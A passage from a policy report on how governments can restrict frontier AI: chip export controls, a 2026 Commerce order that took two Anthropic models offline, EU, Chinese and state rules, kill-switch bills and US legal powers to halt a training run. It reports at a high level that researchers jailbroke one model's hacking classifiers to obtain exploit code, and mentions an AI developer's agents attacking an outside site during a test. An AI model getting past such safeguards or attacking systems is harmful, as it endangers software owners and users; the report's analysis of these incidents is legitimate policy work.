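|---|---|---|
| Reach | Foreign buyers; American companies can buy freely at home | Developers that rent, but not those with their own data centres |
| Visibility | Good at the point of sale, much worse after a resale abroad | Good for the amount of compute, worse for its purpose |
| Default | Shipments to China need a licence; domestic sales do not | Customers can rent freely in the United States |
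| Penalty | Fines and prison for illegal exports | Loss of the machines, if the provider acts |
| Ways around | Installed chips, smuggling, Chinese suppliers | Another provider or a private data centre |
| Staying power | BIS can rewrite its rules quickly | Depends on contracts unless Congress passes a law |

Someone who wilfully breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years under the 2018 act. That penalty should deter an executive at a large chip company more than a small reseller who expects to disappear. A cloud provider, by contrast, currently has an incentive to let a domestic training run continue, because it loses money if it cuts off the customer and faces no penalty if it doesn't.

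Chip controls have changed repeatedly since the start of 2025. That January, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It opened the way for H200 sales to China in December, and in November 2026 it formally repealed the Diffusion Rule while restricting remote access. Developers and chipmakers could reasonably expect the next set of rules to be temporary too. If the defence act passes with the three bills in it, some of the limits on China would be harder for a later president to drop, because repealing them would take another act of Congress.

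## Licensing a model or blocking its release

The chip rules control the hardware used to train models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same body of export law to two finished models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide within hours. No other US order has taken frontier models offline. The department acted by letter, without any law that requires a licence to release a model. The European Union and China have standing rules on release, and members of Congress have proposed some, but nearly all of these rules and bills do not restrict training.

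### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like attempts to get help with hacking.

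Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's investor and supplier, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. BIS uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The department had sent them fairly regularly to American chip companies about particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving access to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent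 resident, including its own employees in the United States. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, and Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

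- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, Americans included, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. A developer that verified its users' nationality could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreigners.

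On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios saw the letter and reported this in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 was still restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

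A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to them on 1 July. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. He could bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

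Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order. It dropped its claims in early July, after the department withdrew the order (Sawicki (2026)), so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### The dispute over the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He thought the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

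Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that recalling models over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer the same way. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

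Those tests came from a company that wanted the order lifted, but the government does not seem to have published an evaluation that contradicts them. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evidence, the basis of the military-intelligence claim and his criteria for lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

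Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. A deadline for repairing Fable 5 might therefore have been enough. But Sacks says officials had already asked for a repair and Anthropic had refused.

The order also hurt organisations the government presumably wanted to help, which lost Mythos 5 while they were using it to find weaknesses in their own software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating a frontier model's security risks and no proportionate remedies for the risks it finds.

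### Whether using a model is an export

When someone abroad uses Fable 5, Anthropic's servers process the request and send back an answer, but the weights never leave the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the export rules do not easily cover this. The rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if the company releases the technology. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code, and BIS has said before that potential access alone is not a release.

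The department could reply that access to a model gives away more than it seems to, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country don't cover that version.

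Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He calls the legal framework "facially plausible", partly because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make, so this argument supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued.

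The military-intelligence ground has a similar problem. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services might well want a model this good at hacking, but says the provision had never before been used to cover every foreigner in every country. The licence requirement applied equally to a Canadian legal-technology worker and a Russian spy. The four House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one for an is-informed letter.

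BIS's old opinions that remote computing is not an export are an even bigger obstacle here than they are for the November rule on rented chips. That rule concerns chips that a supplier ships, or once shipped, abroad, whereas an American company running a model in an American data centre ships nothing.

Despite these doubts, Anthropic took the models offline the same evening. It disagreed with the order but obeyed it, as most companies would if their executives risked prosecution. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic got a temporary injunction 17 days after suing, and the order on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A legally weak order can evidently hold for two or three weeks, but one that had to last six months would have needed to survive in court.

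### Informal licensing after June

Ten days before the letter, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* pointed out. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, let developers give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

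After 12 June the system seemed less voluntary. The government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI agreed, but described this as a short-term step. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if companies did not follow the executive order's procedure. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement "de facto" licensing. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

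The threat of another letter seems to have worked better than the threat of losing federal contracts. The Pentagon spent months trying to get Anthropic to drop two restrictions and failed, while Lutnick got promises about future releases in 18 days. He asked for less, and the company said it already supported most of it. Still, the difference makes sense, because most of a frontier developer's money comes from customers, and an export order can cut it off from every foreign customer.

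The promises concerned testing and release. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI agreed to train more slowly.

### Rules already in force in Europe, China and the states

The EU's AI Act gives the clearest legal power over a finished model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties of such models' developers. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and then request that the developer reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

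The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with its request. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million, or a little over a day's revenue at its May 2026 sales rate. The maximum will probably be more than ten times higher in 2027 because Anthropic has grown so fast, but a fine based on the previous year's turnover will be small relative to the current revenue of any company growing at that speed.

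The Commission cannot use this power to stop a training run, because the Act exempts models that a company is still developing and has not put on the market. It may hear of a run early, since a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission has apparently not ordered a withdrawal yet. If it did, the developer could still sell the model outside the EU.

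China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In practice the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, treats the filing as an approval. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August. By March 2025 the regulator had accepted filings for 346 services.

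The Chinese system is in routine use, but it was built mainly to control content. One technical standard, for example, has developers ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, with political subjects prominent among them, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. A model could pass this test and still be very good at hacking. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the rules do not restrict training.

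American states mostly require disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, equal to about 11 minutes of Anthropic's earnings at its May rate.

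New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with similar duties and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature's first version would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal. Illinois has passed broadly similar legislation. None of the three states seems to have given officials a general power to stop a training run or hold back a model, and no well-known penalties have been imposed under these laws yet.

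In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to shut it down fully, and would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even disclosure rules can meet federal opposition. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on safety plans and incident reports (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

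### Bills in Congress

Three of the four House members who questioned Lutnick in June helped introduce AI bills on 23 July. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The table below compares these and other proposals with existing rules.

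| Measure | Can it stop training? | Can it stop release? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US is-informed letter | The June letter did not | Yes, for foreign users | Used on one company for 18 days |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, within the EU | In force, apparently unused |
| Chinese filing rules | No | Yes, for services to the public | In routine use |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No | No, they mainly punish poor disclosure | California's in force, New York's from January 2027 |
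| AI Kill Switch Act | No | It can shut down a system already on offer | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | Introduced, sponsors rewriting part of it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Yes, until the developer joins a testing programme | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| Amodei's outline | It could delay it | Yes, if independent testers judge the model unsafe | Proposal |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it on a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). Companies would have 15 days to report incidents. Penalties would reach $2 million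 a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

A developer with revenue of $47 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in May, takes in about $129 million a day. The larger fine is about 16% of that, and the smaller one is 1.6%. But a shutdown order would seldom cost a developer all its revenue, since it could keep selling other models, as Anthropic did in June. Defying the order would be profitable only if the forbidden system earned more than $20 million a day after running costs. A company's best model might easily earn that much, though a minor product would not. The sponsors could fix this by tying the fine to revenue or adding the kind of criminal penalty that made the June letter so effective.

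The bill's definitions may be a bigger weakness. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if training it would cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices. The 10²⁶ FLOP run worked out earlier would qualify, at about $138 million if each chip cost an illustrative $2 an hour. But an operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If "system" means a particular model, a new model would escape the law until it had been on sale long enough to earn that much, even though the danger might be greatest in its first weeks. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when the government acted.

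The bill also would not cover an unreleased model, because it applies only to systems that companies offer to others. It is further limited to incidents outside structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That attack involved an unreleased model and began inside a test, so the bill might not have applied to it.

The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to publish information about their models, manage risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If an auditor found a serious problem, the reported terms would not let the government block the model's release.

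As introduced, the Act would also stop states from adding obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan released an outline that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new text had not appeared by the end of the month. The change matters for a moratorium because the original clause might have blocked states from going further than Congress.

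Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill is weaker than the senators' 2023 proposal for a full licensing body, because it makes testing a condition of release but does not clearly require the model to pass.

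*Anthropic's proposal.* Amodei wrote in June, days before the order on Fable 5, that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. The legislation he outlined in November also calls for a risk assessment before training, and a government could delay a training run by setting a demanding standard for that assessment. Among the current proposals, only the Ban Superintelligence Act would require a government permit for a training run.

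Lieu wants his bill passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January. If it isn't, the bill will still have a sponsor in the leadership in the new Congress, when Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that frontier model safety will be among the new majorities' priorities, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

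### The case against licensing

Licensing could protect the companies that already lead the industry, since smaller rivals may be unable to afford the lawyers and safety staff it would require. In Reason magazine's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the Act could also create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies no longer competing to be safer than the rules require. The magazine compares this with commercial drones, blaming years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry.

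High thresholds partly address this objection. A start-up that cannot spend $100 million on a training run would not need to comply with the Kill Switch Act. But a challenger would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor, while the leaders already had approved products on the market. A moratorium on new releases would greatly increase that advantage, since the leaders could keep selling their existing products. It would be fairer to stop training at the same time, or at least to hold every company to the same test.

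Regulators also need a test for telling dangerous models from safe ones, and the argument over Fable 5 suggests that nobody has a good one. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It has proposed scoring each one on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic also suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a regulator that required complete resistance could not approve any model.

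The reactor regulator also had imperfect evidence about piping in 1979, so it made owners prove that their plants were safe. An AI regulator could likewise make developers prove that their models are safe, though this would hold back some harmless models. Poor tests are a serious problem for a system meant to let safe models through. They matter less during a moratorium, because the regulator is not trying to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

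A recent example strengthens the objection about political misuse. Just Security noted that people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved he had been right to throw the company out. None of this shows that Lutnick acted for political reasons, since the jailbreak was real and the department later lifted the order. But without a published standard, the company could not show that it had been treated differently.

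Supporters of licensing reply that this happened without a licensing law. Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace such letters with "meaningful standards and a defined process", and Anthropic asked for something similar on the night it switched the models off. A good statute could require published criteria and independent testers, and allow a quick appeal. The Kill Switch Act would offer little protection by itself, because it leaves the decision to one cabinet member, who would have to consult two other presidential appointees.

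Deadlines and appeals protect a company from an official with a grudge, but they also make it harder for a regulator to keep a whole industry waiting, as the reactor regulator did in 1979 and 2012. A legislature that wanted these protections as well as a long pause would probably have to write the pause into the statute, with its own end date, rather than leave it to the licensing agency.

### The six tests applied to release controls

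Release controls have good *reach* because they depend on where the customers are. The EU can restrict an American or Chinese model in Europe, whoever funded it. The June letter could affect any frontier developer in the United States, since all of them have foreign users and staff.

Officials can easily see a forbidden release, but much less of what a company does with a model before release. The summaries of internal risks that California receives help a little, but the companies write them.

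China differs from the rest in its *default*. A public service there cannot launch until its filing goes through. A developer in the United States or the EU can release a model first, and officials must then find a reason to act.

Fear of prosecution was enough to make Anthropic obey within hours. The fines in the state laws and federal bills are small compared with what a frontier model can earn. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, but it tends to lag behind the growth of the fastest-growing developers.

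The easiest way for a company to get around a ban on release is to use the model internally to help build the next one, and release that when the ban ends. If the order covered only one country, the company could also sell the model in another. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no regulator can recall the copies. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate at home.

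Lutnick imposed the June restrictions with one letter and removed them with another, so they had very little *staying power*. Repealing the EU's rules would take new legislation, although the Commission can decide not to enforce them. An American statute would be about as durable, but so far there are only bills in Congress.

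## Stopping one training run under present US law

The June 2026 export order took effect within hours because Anthropic had customers and foreign staff using two finished models. A moratorium on training would also have to stop companies that have not finished a model. Suppose an American company that takes no federal money is halfway through a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in its own US data centre. It has released nothing from the run. Officials ask it to stop, and it refuses.

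On the assumptions used earlier, the whole run takes 90 days with about 160,000 H100 chips. It is half finished, so 45 days remain, and each day adds about 1.1% of the total compute. The company has saved a copy of the half-trained model, which has been trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the usual American threshold for regulating a model.

No federal law requires permission to train a model, so officials would have to adapt a power that Congress created for another purpose. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the possible powers in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. They deliberately included far-fetched ones, several of which are needed here because the ordinary powers don't fit.

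### The Defense Production Act and its expiry date

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. Three of its seven titles survive. They let the president put defence orders first and allocate resources (Title I), pay companies to expand production (Title III), and collect information and approve agreements between companies (Title VII).

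Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has lately renewed it for months at a time. The expiry date moved from September 2025 to January 2026 and then to September 2026. On 2 September the president signed a stopgap spending law that funds the government until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends the Act to the same date, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the bill covered the Act.

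By late November, Congress appeared not to have extended the Act beyond 11 December. It could attach an extension to another spending law or to the annual defence act, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the future of both as uncertain in mid-November. Congress has let the Act lapse before, from September 1990 through the Gulf War. During that lapse, President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to imitate some of its provisions.

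### Finding out about the run

Section 705 of the DPA is the easiest power to use against the company, but it only lets the president gather information. The president may do so "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and may inspect a company's records, premises and property, as far as necessary to administer the Act or to study what an industry can do.

President Biden apparently relied on this section in October 2023. His Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make companies report the training of powerful models, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. The reporting requirement for models applied at first to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the hypothetical run would have used five times that many. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

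The department began requiring reports by 29 January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No court had decided whether the order was lawful.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that Biden's order was not a proper use of the Defense Production Act. In her view the Act exists to secure supplies of essential goods, and presidents have properly used it for tangible shortages, such as vaccines in a pandemic, whereas Biden used it to regulate a technology because of harms that might happen later. Bullock and colleagues are unconvinced by the argument that the Act covers production and not restriction. They reply that safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product, and that the Commerce Department had already used section 705 to examine cybersecurity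 spending in a military aircraft's supply chain. They concede that the order was unusual because it required reports indefinitely, while earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at one moment.

A subpoena to one company about one run would resemble the older surveys more than Biden's order did, so it would probably stand a better chance in court. The company could still argue that the officials did not want to study the industry and were looking for grounds to shut it down.

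### Buying the machines' time

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it ahead of all its other work. Government agencies use this power routinely for military purchases, and during the COVID-19 pandemic they used it to get masks and ventilators made sooner. Under Commerce Department regulations, each of these contracts carries a "DX" or "DO" rating, and DX orders go first.

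The government could try to use a DX order to fill the data centre with other work. Hiring all 160,000 chips for 45 days would cost about $346 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, and would leave no capacity for training. This would delay the run without formally forbidding it.

But the government would need a defence purpose for all that computing. If it hired the chips and left them idle, a judge could easily conclude that the contract was a pretext. The company could also object that it trains models and does not rent out machines, since the regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

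The Commerce Department can override that exception, though it is unclear whether the Act allows this. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that some federal agencies believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily supply. He also cites James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. A company like SpaceXAI, which already rents chips to Anthropic, would find it harder to claim that it doesn't sell computing.

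### Allocating the machines

The broadest wording in Title I lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Chips are materials and a data centre is a facility. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and officials might argue that a model able to attack power grids threatens both. On that reading, the president could allocate the chips to other uses, or let the company keep them on condition that it stopped the run.

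Bullock and colleagues describe a similar scheme, in which the government would give chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order the others to work on something else. They call it "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. The government used the allocation power in the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. Bullock and colleagues say no administration has used it since the Cold War ended, but Rozenshtein says both Trump and Biden used Title I's broader powers during the pandemic to redirect medical supplies. In either account, the government's aim was to get more supplies to the people who needed them.

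The company's best argument would come from the Act itself. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs any other way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The government could show that advanced chips are scarce, but it would not need the chips, only to keep the company from using them. Officials might answer that Congress attached this condition to controls on the general civilian market and that an order to one company is narrower, but nobody knows which reading a court would prefer.

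Congress may narrow Title I. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the law to 2031 but allow the use of Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would hardly hinder a president who wanted to stop a run, since he can declare a national emergency himself. Text submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) for the defence act would matter more to a long moratorium, because it would limit control of a civilian market to one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days.

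### The threat against Anthropic

The government came closest to using Title I on a frontier developer in February 2026, when Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Rozenshtein wrote the next day that whether the law allowed this depended on exactly what Hegseth demanded.

If Hegseth wanted the same model on different contract terms, the government could argue that it was ordering an existing product. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions were part of the product and that it did not sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favoured the government. The government's case would be weaker if Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, because he would be asking for something new. Rozenshtein compared this with the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones.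 A judge in one of those cases refused the FBI's request, though the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law.

An order to stop training would differ from both demands because the government would not be asking for a product. The company could not complain that officials were forcing it to build something, but the order would also be further from the Act's purpose, which is to get things made.

Hegseth turned to the supply-chain label instead, so the threat never reached a court.

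### An agreement between companies

Section 708 of the DPA deals with the antitrust problem that discourages AI companies from slowing down together. The president can approve a voluntary agreement among competitors, and a company later sued for carrying it out can use that approval as a defence. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use such an agreement to pause, or to limit how fast their training runs grow. Section 708 is also one of the few parts of the Act with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

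An agreement to stop would not bind a company that refused to join. It might still help indirectly, since the company may be refusing because it expects its rivals to continue, and the agreement would let those rivals promise to stop too.

The recent precedent came in June 2026, when Trump invoked the section so that weapons manufacturers could work together on shortages, which CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* linked to the war with Iran. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* put the preparation at nine months. It took that long even though the manufacturers wanted to produce more and had a government customer waiting. At that pace, the hypothetical run would have finished more than seven months before an agreement began.

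### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" certain transactions. It is the usual basis for economic sanctions. By 2021, presidents had declared 71 national emergencies under the main emergency statute and had relied mainly on IEEPA in 65 of them.

The law lets officials prohibit transactions, but its other requirements make it hard to use against a training run. The threat must come largely from outside the United States, and the transaction must involve a foreign country or a foreign national. A company training a model on its own computers in its own building is not making a transaction with anyone.

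Officials might argue that IEEPA applies to an AI company because it has foreign shareholders. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of an Illinois charity, and in 2002 a federal appeals court accepted that foreigners could have enough of an interest in an American organisation's property for IEEPA to apply. But that case concerned money that the government suspected of supporting terrorism abroad, and a court would have to extend the ruling a long way to cover an AI company in which a foreign fund owned some shares.

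The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read this law broadly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in February 2026, it held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, rejecting the administration's argument that a power to "regulate" imports included a power to tax them. Rozenshtein describes the ruling as an application of the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to use clear words when it gives officials a vast power. He thinks the doctrine would also count against broad readings of the DPA. An order to stop one company's training run might not seem vast, but a judge would notice that the same reading would let the president stop any training run in the country.

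IEEPA would be more useful once the company tried to sell the model abroad. The government could then make foreign subscriptions conditional on a safety evaluation. However, the law exempts "informational materials," and nobody has settled whether that includes models.

**Section 606(c).** A stranger possibility is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close or take over radio stations and certain other devices in a proclaimed war or national emergency. Those other devices must be able to emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress added the navigation language in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers might follow American radio signals to their targets.

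Most computers emit some radiation in that range, and a connected one can help somebody navigate, so section 606(c), read literally, might let the president switch off the data centre. But the machines in a training cluster communicate largely through optical fibre and are poorly suited to guiding aircraft. Bullock and colleagues report that no president has used the section, and they think one is unlikely to use it for AI. A court would probably regard such an order as an abuse of an old law's loose wording.

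The Federal Trade Commission has reached settlements that made companies delete models built from illegally collected data. To stop a training run this way, it would need evidence of a similar violation, and would have to negotiate or litigate while the run continued.

### Locking out foreign employees

Export control offers a faster route, though this is an inference from the June 2026 order and nobody has tried it on a model in training. The Commerce Department could send the hypothetical company a letter like the one in June, covering the half-trained model, its weights and its training software. The company would then have to deny access to them to every employee who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident.

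In one respect, the department would have a stronger case than it did in June, because engineers working on a training run may handle the weights and source code, which Fable 5's customers never saw. The company also could not argue that the material was public, since it has released nothing.

The letter still would not forbid training, and the company could carry on if it had enough American engineers to keep the machines running. A large run needs constant attention because chips fail and the training sometimes becomes unstable, so losing part of the team might slow it or force a short halt. The effect would depend on who worked there. The department would also need evidence that the model posed the kind of risk the export rules cover, such as use by a foreign military intelligence service, but it would have no released product to test.

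Some export rules also apply to what Americans do. Without a licence, a "US person" may not support foreign military intelligence services in certain countries, or the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Bullock and colleagues note that the department can extend these rules to particular activities by letter. To stop a training run this way, the department would have to connect it to one of those prohibited activities, and it would have a weak case if officials merely thought the finished model might help a terrorist.

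### The steel mills and the president's own authority

If no statute applied, the president might order the company to stop and cite a constitutional duty to protect the country. President Truman tried something similar in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running.

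The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that this order came from neither. The DPA of that time let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government had not met them and called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress later let that power lapse, so today's president has even less to rely on than Truman had.

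Courts now mostly use the framework in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an act and weakest when Congress has ruled it out. In between, when Congress has been silent, the outcome may depend on events. An order based on the allocation power would fall in the strongest category if a court accepted the government's reading of Title I. An order not based on a statute would probably fall in the middle category, because Congress has neither allowed nor forbidden the president to stop a training run. The company might argue that Congress has considered AI licensing bills and declined to pass them, but judges usually give little weight to failed bills.

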